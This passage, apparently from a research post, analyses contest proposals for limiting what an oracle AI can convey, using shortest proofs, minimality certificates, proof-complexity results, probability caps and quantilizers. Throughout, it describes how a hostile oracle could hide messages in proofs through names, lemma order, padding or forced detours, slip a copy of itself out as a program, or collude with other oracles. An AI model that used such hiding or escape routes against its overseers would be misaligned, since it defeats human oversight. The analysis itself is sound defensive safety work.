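Since t(o) is always less than 1, it cannot outweigh even a one-bit difference in length. It only affects the ranking of proofs of equal length, where the one that comes first in dictionary order scores higher. With λ = 0.1, the three proofs now score about 0.563, 0.544 and 0.431, so 0110 is the only best answer.

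For longer proofs, this uniqueness is mostly theoretical. The rewards for two 1,000-bit proofs that differ only in their last bit differ by λ × 10⁻³⁰¹, and no realistic training process could make an oracle respond to such a small difference. Changes near the start of the proof lower the reward more than changes near the end, so an oracle trying to send a message would put it as late as possible.

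The operators can remove some ties without relying on the oracle's motives. Before anyone reads the proof, a simple program could rename all the variables by a fixed rule, put independent lemmas in a standard order and run the checker again. This would erase any message in the names or the order of the lemmas. It would not help if the oracle had chosen between two different arguments of the same length.

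### Requiring a certificate

Gurkenglas's certificate works as a filter. The oracle submits a proof o together with a certificate c, and a program releases o only if it can verify two things:

1. o is a valid proof of the theorem.
2. c is a valid proof that no string shorter than o proves the theorem.

The program then deletes c. In the example, the oracle could supply certificates for 0110 and 1001 but not for 10110. A certificate for 10110 would have to prove a false statement, which is impossible if the formal system is sound.

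A certificate about length alone does not break the tie between the four-bit proofs. The operators must ask for a stronger certificate showing that no valid proof comes earlier in shortest-first order, and this also rules out 1001.

| Proof | Reward for length alone, λ = 0.1 | Reward with tie-breaking | Certificate that no proof is shorter | Certificate that no proof is earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
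| 0110 | 0.6 | 0.563 | Possible | Possible |
| 1001 | 0.6 | 0.544 | Possible | Impossible |
| 10110 | 0.5 | 0.431 | Impossible | Impossible |

Suppose an oracle wants people to read 10110 for reasons of its own. Under the length charge, it can get 10110 released by accepting a slightly lower reward. The filter blocks 10110 however much the oracle wants people to read it. With the stronger certificate, the oracle can only submit 0110 or have nothing released.

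The filter depends on a sound checker and on an oracle that can find the certificate, which may be far harder to find than the proof. The filter also gives the oracle no reason to answer, but the operators can add one by giving it a reward of 1 in the erasure event for a pair that passes and 0 otherwise. Many certificates may then earn the same reward, which is harmless if nobody reads them. Like Christiano's filter, the program should report at a fixed time.

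Someone in the thread asked how the operators could know that a proof was the shortest. The answer was to have the oracle prove that "that proof is shortest and this proof is shortest", which seems to require the certificate to be the shortest of its kind too. That would matter if people read the certificate, but Gurkenglas's proposal hides it from them.

The two mechanisms also fail differently. Suppose the shortest proof is 990 bits long, but the shortest one the oracle can find is 1,000 bits. The filter gives people nothing, while the length charge gives them the 1,000-bit proof, and they can't tell whether the extra ten bits reflect the limits of the oracle's ability or carry a message.

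### Taking the shortest of several proofs

Another suggestion in the thread is to run several different oracles and take the shortest of their proofs, which avoids certificates. Someone objected that the contest rules generally excluded other oracles working on the same problem. The reply was that a careful entrant who understood the setup might be able to use them.

One reason for excluding them, that an oracle's published forecast can influence what the others forecast, does not apply to proofs.

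Taking the shortest proof is also more robust than requiring all the oracles to agree, because it needs only one honest and capable oracle. If three oracles submit 10110, 1001 and 0110, a program that applies shortest-first order releases 0110. Under the agreement rule, a single dishonest oracle can block every answer.

The operators could even do without λ. In the erasure event, they could give the whole reward to the oracle whose valid proof comes first in the order, and divide it if several oracles submit that same proof. An oracle that doesn't know what its rivals have found then has a reason to submit whichever proof it can find that is earliest in the order. It gets no reward for staying silent, however long its proof is.

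This arrangement fails if the oracles cooperate. They could all withhold 0110 and 1001, submit 10110 and share the reward equally, each earning the same as if they had all submitted 0110. Identical copies might settle on such a plan without communicating, for the same reasons as Christiano's genies. The result also depends on what the oracles can find.

### Can the shortest proof contain a hidden message?

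One participant asked whether a shortest proof must be free of hidden messages. The oracle cannot have put one there, provided that the operators receive the first proof in shortest-first order. The theorem, the axioms and the way of writing proofs as strings then determine every symbol, so two oracles with opposite goals would have to give the same text.

The operators must fix all of these before they ask the question, and the oracle must not influence them. A small change to the encoding can change which proof comes first. For example, swapping the 0s and 1s in the example above turns 0110 into 1001, 1001 into 0110, and 10110 into 01001. The first string in the order is still 0110, but it now stands for the proof that previously came second.

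Changing the axioms or the library of known results has a larger effect. A proof can cite a lemma from the library instead of proving it, so adding the right lemma could make the proof of 10110 the shortest of the three. An oracle that could choose among 1,024 encodings or libraries would regain up to 10 bits of influence, even if the checker accepted only the shortest proof. It could do this without changing the checker, for example by contributing lemmas to the library for an apparently unrelated purpose.

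The operators could also reintroduce a choice by accident. If they try other encodings until they get a proof they find readable, the text depends on their preferences as well as on the theorem. That is less dangerous than a choice made by the oracle, unless they ask the oracle which encoding to try next.

The shortest proof could be very hard to follow, so readers may well want an explanation. For example, a proof that saves a few bits by reusing one obscure lemma in five unrelated places would be chosen over a clear proof that treats each case separately. If the oracle then writes an explanation in ordinary English, it can again choose its words freely, and making the formal proof unique has achieved little.

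### Contest entries that reward short programs

Some entries to the 2019 contest asked for computer programs and scored them partly on length, but not always to make the answer unique. One concerned 100 mice that had various cancers and had been given different treatments five years earlier. The oracle had to write a program to read a plain-language description of a mouse, its cancer and its treatment, and estimate how long the mouse would live. If nobody was going to read the answer, an automated system would test the program on the 100 mice and score it on accuracy and shortness.

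The entrant included length to stop the oracle from submitting itself as the program. Operators who ran that program would be running a copy of the oracle outside its restrictions. A fixed size limit well below the oracle's own size would also prevent this. Neither method rules out a smaller dangerous program.

The length penalty could also favor a program that stores the test results in a table, if the oracle knows how long each mouse lived. A lifespan of up to 1,023 days takes 10 bits, so a table for the 100 test mice needs only 1,000 bits, plus some code to tell the descriptions apart. A program that could interpret plain language and apply some knowledge of cancer would be much longer. The best-scoring answer might therefore be perfect on the test mice and useless for any other mouse. Testing the program on mice whose results the oracle cannot know would prevent this.

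A similar entry called for a program that could predict, in one minute, how well a machine learning system would perform after a month of training. The score again depended on accuracy and shortness. The test was a single training run, so an oracle that could foresee the result might submit a program that ignores its input and prints the right number, which would be hard to beat on either measure.

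A third entry makes shortness the main goal by asking the oracle to compress data. The operators supply a string, and the oracle must write a program that prints it. The reward is large and negative if the program fails, and otherwise inversely proportional to the program's length. The entry relies on the minimum description length principle, which is that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest full description of it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million random digits has to more or less list them.

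This entry is the closest to the shortest-proof proposal, because every program either prints the string or doesn't, and only length distinguishes those that do. It also has the same gap, since programs of equal length earn equal rewards and the oracle can choose among them until the operators add shortest-first order.

For comparison, Giammona's second entry to *Contest* proposed requesting a program that could beat a given opponent at a game. The program would score 1 if it won more than half of the matches and 0 otherwise. Length did not affect the score, so a copy of the oracle would score as well as a small program that could only play the game.

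### Charging for steps in theorem provers

Penalizing length can also make a theorem prover more efficient. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AlphaProof, a prover that learns by trial and reward. Such provers can build a proof one tactic at a time, and a standard way to make a learning system finish quickly is to subtract a point for every step. A proof of 12 tactics would then score −12 and a proof of 15 tactics −15.

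Short proofs are easier to search for. If a prover considers 100 possible tactics at each step, there are 10 billion sequences of five tactics and a trillion sequences of six. A prover that learns to prefer shorter proofs spends less of its search on unnecessary steps.

A penalty of this kind does not guarantee the shortest proof. Training adjusts the prover to do well on average over many theorems, so on a particular theorem it may find a 15-step proof and miss a 12-step one. The penalty also does not distinguish between two proofs with the same number of tactics.

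The penalty also counts tactics rather than symbols. Suppose a theorem says that some number above 1,000 has a certain property, and every number above 1,000 in fact has it. The prover can name its witness in one tactic, and the penalty is one point whether it picks 1,001 or a 200-digit number. The choice among 200-digit numbers can carry about 664 bits. An oracle's operators would therefore have to penalize every symbol that people will read.

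## Can anyone check that a proof is the shortest?

The filter Gurkenglas proposed needs a minimality certificate, which is a second proof showing that no valid proof is shorter than the first. Every shortest proof has such a certificate, but it may be too long for any oracle to write or any checker to read.

### What exhaustive search guarantees

Suppose the operators have fixed a formal system and a way of writing its proofs as strings of bits. If a theorem has a valid proof, a program can find the first one in shortest-first order by running the checker on every string in turn. In the example with the proofs 0110, 1001 and 10110, the program would reject the 14 strings of one to three bits and the six four-bit strings from 0000 to 0101 before it reached 0110.

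This search never ends if the theorem has no proof, but it always ends if the proof length is limited. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) remarked that it is easy to construct a machine that determines whether a formula has a proof of n symbols, and asked how long the machine would need.

The record of a failed search is a minimality certificate. Each entry shows the checker rejecting one string, and any system that can describe the steps of a computer program can confirm each rejection. Every true claim of minimality therefore has a proof, but the proof can be enormous. There are about 2³⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, strings shorter than 300 bits, and 300 bits is less than 38 characters of text. A billion computers that each tested a billion strings a second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A program could skip ungrammatical strings, but the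 number left would still grow exponentially with length.

All this assumes that length means the number of symbols. Counting lines or steps instead can make the question unanswerable, because a line can be any length and so infinitely many proofs may have the same number of lines. *The undecidability of k-provability* (Buss, 1991) proves this for the sequent calculus, a standard system for reasoning with "for all" and "there exists". For any set of numbers that a program can list, there is a formula φ(x) and a fixed k such that φ(n) has a proof of at most k lines exactly when n is in the set. One such set contains the code numbers of all programs that eventually stop, and Turing proved that no program can decide which numbers belong to it. So some true claims of the form "this formula has no proof of k lines" have no certificate of any length. The provers described earlier measure length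 in tactics, which are a kind of step, so operators who want certificates should not use that measure.

### Why short certificates cannot be expected in every case

Computer scientists call a problem easy if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of such problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols is in NP, since the proof is the certificate.

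Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that this problem is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". A polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which most researchers believe is false.

A minimality certificate has to show that no proof of fewer than n symbols exists. Such claims belong to coNP, the class of claims that can be refuted with a short certificate whenever they are false. They are as hard as any in that class, so if every true one had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

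An oracle's operators start with a valid proof, but in general this doesn't help them check whether it is the shortest. *Minimum Propositional Proof Length is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate* (Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues, 2000) shows this with a construction that uses resolution, a simple system that underlies many automated solvers. Resolution works with clauses, which are lists of alternatives such as "p or not q". From "A or p" and "B or not p" it infers "A or B". A derivation that reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives left, is called a refutation, because it shows that the original clauses contradict one another.

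The construction starts from a circuit of AND and OR gates. Let ρ be the smallest number of inputs that must be on to turn on the output. Finding ρ is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Alekhnovich and colleagues translate the circuit into clauses and add extra clauses so that deriving each input takes m steps. The shortest refutation then takes about ρ · m steps, so ρ can be worked out from its length. A longer refutation that uses every input is easy to write down but doesn't reveal ρ. If every shortest refutation had a short minimality certificate, the refutation and certificate together would prove that no smaller set of inputs works, and NP would again equal coNP.

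This limit also applies to a superintelligent oracle, which might find certificates far faster than people expect but cannot write a short certificate if none exists.

Accepting a proof that is merely close to the shortest does not avoid the problem. Alekhnovich and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can always come within a factor of

2^(log^(1−o(1)) n)

of the minimum length, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. This factor grows faster than any fixed power of log n, so it eventually exceeds 100 or a million. The result covers textbook systems for propositional logic as well as resolution, usually whether length means symbols or steps. It also holds when the program receives a proof and has to find a shorter one.

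For resolution, Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, found a much larger gap. They start with the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula F true, and they turn F into another formula G of size r. If such a choice exists, G has a refutation of fewer than r^c steps. If not, every refutation of G has more than 2^(r^(1/d)) steps. They can bring c as close to 1 and d as close to 2 as they like. The theorem concerns growth as r increases, but to illustrate the scale, the limiting values at r = 10,000 would give 10,000 steps in one case and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, in the other. A program that always found a refutation roughly as short as the shortest could tell the two cases apart.

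Their method is also directly relevant to minimality certificates. G is a modified version of the statement "F has a refutation of s steps", and refuting that statement means proving that F has no refutation of that length. If some choice of values makes F true, this is easy to prove, because the choice exposes an error in any supposed refutation. If F is contradictory, resolution needs an exponential number of steps to refute the modified statement, even when s is fairly small. Atserias and Müller tried to prove the same for the unmodified statement and could not. A certificate written in resolution may therefore be exponentially longer than the proof it accompanies, although a stronger system might allow a shorter one.

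These results assume that P ≠ NP or NP ≠ coNP, neither of which has been proved. The lower bounds that don't need these assumptions are very weak. Gödel wrote that the time needed to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols grows at least in proportion to n, and Buss later proved it. But just reading a text of n symbols takes that long. Gödel thought it entirely possible that time proportional to n or n² would be enough. If it were, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

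Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, takes mathematical discovery to be inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. He says some of that difficulty lies in deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, for values of n that are not excessively large. If so, no method can answer all such questions quickly. This argument rests on experience, which does not include a superintelligent oracle, but the hardness theorems make the same conclusion likely.

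### Why a particular theorem may still have a short certificate

A worst-case result shows that some cases of a problem are hard. It doesn't show that the theorems people care about are among them, and these papers use formulas built to be hard.

Some claims that no short proof exists have surprisingly short proofs. One example is the claim that ordinary arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1 with n symbols or fewer. The number of strings an exhaustive search would have to check grows exponentially with n, but Buss cites results by Pavel Pudlák showing that the claim has a proof in arithmetic whose length is roughly proportional to n. The proof defines truth for formulas of limited length and uses that definition to rule out a contradiction, without checking each string.

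Certifying that a proof is the shortest is usually harder than ruling out proofs of 0 = 1. If arithmetic is consistent, no proof of 0 = 1 exists at any length, so one general reason excludes them all. The certificate for a 1,000-bit proof must show that 999 bits are too few when 1,000 are enough, and there may be no reason for this apart from the details of the encoding.

For very small problems, programs can find the exact minimum. *How To Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability* (2024) describes a branch-and-bound search for shortest resolution proofs, which abandons a partial proof once it can no longer lead to a proof shorter than the best one found. The researchers tested the method on contradictory formulas of up to nine clauses. One of their aims was to find, for each number of clauses, the longest refutation that any such formula requires. They confirmed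 the first eight known values and cut the time spent finding shortest proofs by a factor of seven. Listing the formulas had become a bigger obstacle than minimizing their proofs. Nine-clause formulas are tiny compared with open problems in mathematics, so this is weak evidence about the theorems an oracle would face.

### How the shortest proof depends on the system

Operators might try to shorten both the proof and its certificate by moving to a stronger formal system. In 1936 Gödel announced a theorem about how much this can shorten proofs, for a series of systems that begins with ordinary arithmetic. The next system also reasons about sets of numbers, the one after that about sets of such sets, and so on. Some statements that are provable in one system have vastly shorter proofs in the next. No computable function of the shorter proof's length gives an upper limit on the length needed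 in the weaker system.

Gödel stated his theorem for proof length measured in steps and never published a proof of it. Others later proved it for length measured in symbols, and Buss explains that this can be done with statements about consistency. One such statement is that arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1 with N symbols or fewer, where N is a large number. The next system can prove that arithmetic is consistent, and the statement then follows in a few lines for any N. A proof in arithmetic itself needs at least N^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. If N is 2^65,536, which takes only a few symbols to write as a tower of 2s, that proof would need at least about 10¹⁹⁷ symbols even if ε were only 0.01.

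A proof's length also depends on whether it can use definitions. Suppose each of 30 definitions uses the one before it twice. A proof that can refer to the last definition by name needs one word for it, while a proof without definitions must contain about a billion copies of the first expression.

Operators can ask for the proof in one system and the certificate in a stronger one. Nobody has to read the certificate, so it can use unfamiliar concepts. But operators have to trust that the stronger system proves only true statements, since a false certificate could lead them to accept a proof that isn't the shortest.

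However strong a system the operators choose, though, some minimality claims are likely to have only long certificates in it. *Proof Complexity Notes* explains that Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether any system has a short proof of every true statement of propositional logic. Such a system would put a coNP-complete problem in NP, so NP would equal coNP, which is thought unlikely.

### Why programs are harder than proofs

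Several of the contest entries described earlier asked for a short program instead of a short proof, including one that asked for the shortest program that prints a given string. There may be no certificate that such a program is the shortest.

In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved a limit on formal systems that prove only true statements and whose proofs a program can check. For each such system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string, that every program printing it is longer than L bits.

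1. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in the system, looking for one that shows that some string x has no program of L bits or fewer.
2. Tell the program to print the first such x it finds and stop.
3. The program needs a fixed number of bits, c, for the search and about log₂ L bits to store L. If c is 10,000 and L is 10,100, its length is about 10,014 bits.
4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than L would have printed x, and the system would have proved a false statement. The search therefore never succeeds.

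Only finitely many programs have L bits or fewer, so they can print only finitely many strings. Every other string needs a longer program, but the system can't prove this about any particular string.

This limit doesn't apply to proofs, because the checker eventually accepts or rejects each shorter candidate. A shorter program, however, may keep running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever print the string. The operators can avoid this problem by asking for the shortest program that prints the string within, say, a million steps. Exhaustive search can then, in principle, confirm that a program is the shortest, although there are as many candidates as before.

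### How far machine-written proofs are from the shortest

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs written by other AI systems. They note that provers rewarded only for correctness tend to produce redundant steps. One prover's solution to a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) ran to 4,357 lines.

The system first deletes tactics that have no effect. The model then proposes several shorter versions, Lean checks them, and the system keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from that one. The model learned from 145,000 machine-written proofs, without any human examples of how to shorten them. In one form of training, its reward was the fraction of the proof it removed.

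Gu and colleagues tested the system on solutions to competition problems from two standard collections, miniF2F and PutnamBench, and on four IMO proofs. They measured length in tokens, the words and symbols of the Lean text.

| Proofs | Number | Mean length before | Mean length after | Average cut per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
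| IMO 2025, problem 1 | 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| IMO 2025, problem 3 | 1 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| IMO 2025, problem 4 | 1 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| IMO 2025, problem 5 | 1 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

The mean length of the PutnamBench proofs fell by only 45%, less than the average cut per proof, because the system was less effective at shortening long proofs. The proofs were still not minimal after six rounds with 64 attempts each, since two more rounds with 1,024 attempts shortened them significantly further.

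In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) started from the same miniF2F and PutnamBench proofs, but gave an off-the-shelf language model a library of 9,237 strategies for simplifying proofs and let it plan, rewrite and repair. This shortened the proofs by an average of 88% on miniF2F and 70% on PutnamBench. At the average rates, a PutnamBench proof of 1,000 tokens would shrink to 300 tokens with Lean Refactor and 430 with ProofOptimizer. Lean Refactor also shortened proofs from several research projects by more than 20%. The two methods' nearly equal results on miniF2F could mean that those proofs are close to their minimum length, or only that both methods stop finding cuts at similar lengths.

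*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. Establishing each repeated piece once and then reusing it can shorten a proof. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the saving available this way, compared with 73% in mathlib. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the figures were 55% and 86%. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

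An oracle could hide a message in unnecessary claims like these, though nothing in Aryal's findings suggests that OpenAI's model does so. Padding is so common in machine-written proofs that finding it would not show that an oracle is dishonest.

These studies only set upper limits on the length of the shortest proof, because a shorter one may exist even when a tool fails to find it. The choice of measure matters too. ProofOptimizer's token count ignores comments and doesn't penalize long names, so an oracle that minimized it could still encode 38 bits in every eight-letter name.

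Short Lean proofs can also be slow to check, because one brief command may start a very long calculation. Lu and colleagues found only a weak relation between a proof's length and its compile time. Some of the proofs that Gu and colleagues shortened ran much more slowly than the originals, usually because brute force had replaced a faster method. The NP results above assume that the time to check a proof is polynomial in its length. An operator using Lean would therefore need to set a time limit on the checker and define the shortest proof as the shortest one that passes within that limit.

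### Settling for a nearly shortest proof

If the operators can't get a certificate that a proof is the shortest, they could ask for a weaker one showing that it is within k bits of the shortest. For a 1,000-bit proof and k = 200, the certificate has to rule out only proofs shorter than 800 bits, but an exhaustive search would still have to check about 2⁸⁰⁰ strings. When k is large, the certificate can be trivial. A valid proof has to state its theorem, so if the statement takes 400 bits, a 1,000-bit proof is at most 600 bits longer than the shortest.

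The oracle can still choose among all valid proofs within the permitted range, and that choice may convey more than k bits. Suppose it can insert a harmless 10-bit step at any of a million places in the shortest proof, at most once in each place. A slack of 10 bits allows one such step, and the step's position carries about 20 bits. The table shows the total for different amounts of slack.

| Slack k | Extra steps allowed | Bits conveyed with 1,000 places | Bits conveyed with 1,000,000 places |
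|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 43 | 93 |
| 100 | 10 | 78 | 178 |
| 200 | 20 | 138 | 338 |

Even the smallest entry is twice the 5 bits that Armstrong and O'Rourke's imagined operators would trust. The table leaves out choices that don't change the length, such as the order of independent lemmas, and assumes that the oracle can insert only one kind of step. With eight kinds, each inserted step would carry another 3 bits.

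A simple program can remove this sort of padding without knowing how long the shortest proof is. It deletes one step, runs the checker again and keeps the change if the proof still passes. It repeats this until every remaining step is necessary. For a proof of 1,000 steps, this takes at most about 500,000 checks.

An oracle that expects this treatment can make its extra steps necessary. It can derive X from A and then B from X, even when B follows directly from A, so that deleting X breaks the proof. One such detour, chosen from 32 possibilities, carries 5 bits of information.

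## How does a length-based measure limit the oracle's choice, and when can the answer be cut to a prefix?

An oracle that must submit a nearly shortest proof can still pick from many proofs of almost the same length. In another entry to *Contest*, Gurkenglas proposed limiting that choice directly, by capping how likely the oracle may make each answer. It is meant for questions whose possible answers people can define mathematically, even if they can't check them in practice.

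### Capping the probability of each answer

The operators first fix a base measure μ, a probability distribution over all strings that does not depend on the question. Gurkenglas suggested one that spreads probability geometrically over lengths and evenly over the strings of each length. In the simplest version, length 0 has probability 1/2, length 1 has 1/4, length 2 has 1/8, and so on. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so each of them has probability

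μ(x) = 2^−(n+1) / 2ⁿ = 2^−(2n+1).

Each extra bit therefore makes a string four times less likely.

The operators also define L, the set of acceptable answers, such as all valid proofs of a theorem. Let μ(L) be the total probability of the strings in L. For x in L, μ(x | L) = μ(x)/μ(L) is the chance of getting x by drawing strings from μ and discarding those outside L. For strings outside L, μ(x | L) is zero. The procedure has three steps.

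1. The oracle chooses a distribution P over answers.
2. It gives the proof checker a proof that P(x) ≤ c · μ(x | L) for every string x, where c is a number that the operators have chosen.
3. If the checker accepts this proof, a trusted program draws one answer from P and shows it to people.

The oracle can't make the draw itself, because the operators can't tell from a single answer which distribution it came from. To avoid this problem, a later version of the entry has the oracle write a program and prove that the program's outputs satisfy the cap. The operators run the program with their own random bits. They should then delete both the program and the proof, since either could contain a message.

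The table applies the rule to the three valid proofs from the earlier example.

| Proof | μ(x) | Share of L | Highest probability at c = 2 | Smallest c that allows it for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 1/512 | 4/9 | 8/9 | 2.25 |
| 1001 | 1/512 | 4/9 | 8/9 | 2.25 |
| 10110 | 1/2,048 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 9 |

At c = 2, an oracle optimizing for people to read 10110 succeeds at most two times in nine. The cap therefore restricts the oracle more than a length penalty does, but less than a minimality certificate does.

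### How the cap limits harm

Let h(x) be the harm that results if people read x, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the cap by h(x) and adding up over all strings gives

Σ P(x) · h(x) ≤ c · Σ μ(x | L) · h(x).

The left side is the expected harm from the oracle's answer, and the right side is c times the expected harm from a random acceptable answer. The inequality holds regardless of the oracle's goals or intelligence. It also limits the probability of harm. If a random acceptable answer would do damage one time in a million, an oracle with c = 1,024 has at most about a 0.1% chance of doing damage.

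The derivation fails if operators let benefits cancel harms. Suppose half of the random answers do one unit of harm and the other half do one unit of good. The average harm is then zero, so the bound of c times the average is also zero. But at c = 2 the oracle can choose only from the harmful half and do one unit of harm every time. Operators therefore have to measure harm without subtracting benefits.

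The cap also has to apply to every answer separately. Chatbot developers often use a looser limit, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out. When they train a model on human feedback, they penalize its average departure from a base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the base model would give some dangerous answer with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The trained model could give that answer one time in a thousand, behave like the base model otherwise, and still depart from it by less than one bit on average. Under a cap of c = 2, the probability of the dangerous answer could rise only to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹.

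### Counting bits of selection

The oracle has log₂(c) bits of selection. If L contains 1,024 equally likely answers, c = 1,024 gives the oracle 10 bits, enough to pick any one of them. With c = 32, it has 5 bits and must spread its probability over at least 32 answers.

With c = 1 the oracle cannot favour any answer. P and μ(x | L) both add up to 1, so P can't be lower than μ for one string without being higher for another, and the two must be identical. Gurkenglas still counted one bit, because the oracle can decide whether to answer. The oracle would also need to know all of L to match μ exactly. A larger c makes the proof easier to find but gives the oracle more influence. If operators raise c after every refusal, the oracle has a reason to refuse.

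The low-bandwidth oracle is a special case. If L is the set of all b-bit strings, each string has a share of 2⁻ᵇ, so setting c = 2ᵇ caps each string's probability at 1, which is no restriction. For the 5-bit messages that the operators trusted in the earlier example, c is 32. If they chose c = 4 instead, each message's probability would be capped at 1/8, and the oracle would have to spread its answer over at least eight of the 32 messages.

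The cap allows much longer answers than a short list does. Gurkenglas gave the example of asking "Is this theorem provable?" A low-bandwidth oracle could only answer yes or no. With a cap, people could also read a proof supporting the answer, while the oracle's choice of proof would still amount to only a few bits.

The base measure doesn't have to depend on length. One entry to *Contest* asked a low-bandwidth oracle to find the most serious bug in a piece of software by choosing a location and a type of bug. A commenter noted that existing tools for locating faults could supply a prior distribution, so the oracle would need less bandwidth on average. If there are 10,000 locations and four types of bug, a free choice takes 15.3 bits. If the tool gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 50, c = 50 is enough, which takes only 5.6 bits. But the operators have to choose c beforehand, so they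 would miss bugs that the tool gives a very low probability.

Another entry used the same measure of influence to deal with hostile messages in a forecast. People would promise to write a message to their past selves after an erasure, and the oracle would forecast the distribution of such messages. A hostile AI that had taken over by then might have written some of them. The entrant proposed drawing 100 messages, leaving them unread, and asking a simple program a question about the whole batch, such as how many sounded panicked. The program would add random noise to its count so that changing one message could multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.01. Database managers use this technique, called differential privacy, to protect individual records. If a hostile AI wrote ten of the messages, it could multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105, which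 is 0.14 bits of influence. However, people would learn very little from the noisy count. The entrant agreed that enough noise to protect people who read the messages themselves would scramble the messages entirely.

### Quantilizers

Gurkenglas's entry relies on the reasoning behind quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She was addressing the kind of problem that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates, in which a system maximises its stock market profits regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trades a cautious person might make. It ranks them by how well they serve its stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. Actions in that fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and all others have probability zero, so a quantilizer obeys the cap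 with c = 1/q. If it picks from the top tenth, c is 10 and it has 3.3 bits of selection.

Taylor also proved that this is the best way to use a given cap. *When to use quantilization* explains that if no action's probability may exceed a fixed multiple of its probability in the base distribution, a system achieves the most by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap permits. The comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends the method when people can describe a safe way of acting but know nothing about the possible costs except that they are never negative.

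By the theorem, an oracle with a hidden goal does best by giving all its probability to the 1/c of L that most serves that goal. People choose a quantilizer's ranking, and with luck it has little to do with harm. A hostile oracle could instead rank answers by how much harm they do. The limit on expected harm is the same in both cases, but the hostile oracle would reach it. Gurkenglas acknowledged this and wrote that the proposal assumes quantilization remains safe even if an adversary chooses the ranking.

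Training a quantilizer is another difficulty. An author proposing a different safeguard called it an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Gurkenglas's oracle needs no special training to obey the cap, because the checker enforces it.

If the operators can draw from L themselves, they can also enforce a cap without any proof by drawing N acceptable answers at random and letting the oracle pick one. The probability that x is among the draws is at most N · μ(x | L), so c = N. This would work for a question with many known answers, where the only difficulty is finding a good one, but not for an unproved theorem, since practically no random string is a valid proof.

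### One short proof and 4,096 long ones

Suppose a theorem has one valid proof of 10 bits and 4,096 valid proofs of 16 bits. The short proof has a base probability of 2⁻²¹. Each long proof has a base probability of 2⁻³³, and since 4,096 is 2¹², their probabilities also add up to 2⁻²¹. The short proof therefore has half of the probability in L.

At c = 1, the operators get the short proof half of the time and a random long one otherwise. At c = 2, the oracle can give the short proof for certain. It can also avoid the short proof, but then it must give all 4,096 long ones the same probability, so it can't hide a message in its choice among them. To give one particular long proof for certain, it needs c = 2⁻²⁰/2⁻³³ = 8,192, or 13 bits, of which one rules out the short proof and 12 pick out a single long one.

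These figures depend on how steeply the base measure falls with length. Let r be the factor by which each extra bit reduces the probability of a length. A string of n bits then has probability

μ(x) = (1 − r) · (r/2)ⁿ,

and the measure used so far has r = 1/2. The table shows the same 4,097 proofs with a flatter measure and a steeper one.

| r | Share of the short proof | c for the short proof | c for one chosen long proof |
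|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9% | 35 (5.1 bits) | 4,216 (12.0 bits) |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 (1 bit) | 8,192 (13 bits) |
| 0.25 | 98.5% | 1.016 (0.02 bits) | 266,240 (18.0 bits) |

With r = 0.9, the many long proofs together outweigh the short one, so even an honest oracle needs over 5 bits of selection to give the shortest answer. A steep measure lets the oracle give the short proof with almost no selection, but requires a lot of selection for any chosen long proof.

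Gurkenglas described the entry as a generalization of the shortest-proof idea. That description is accurate for very steep measures. As r approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the shortest proofs, and at c = 1 a random draw breaks any ties among them. The description fits less well at r = 1/2. If the theorem had 40,960 proofs of 16 bits instead of 4,096, the short proof would hold 1/11 of the probability, and c would have to be 11 to guarantee that the oracle gives it.

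### Cutting an answer to a prefix

The entry also claims that if L consists of all the strings that begin with a particular prefix, c = 2 lets the oracle give the prefix alone.

Suppose the operators want the smaller prime factor of a large number, written in 40 bits, and will accept any text that begins with those 40 bits. They can define this set without knowing the factor. In general, let the prefix have k bits. There are 2ʲ ways to add j more bits, and each resulting string has probability 2^−(2k+2j+1). Together, the strings with j extra bits have probability 2^−(2k+1) · 2⁻ʲ, so the total for all values of j is

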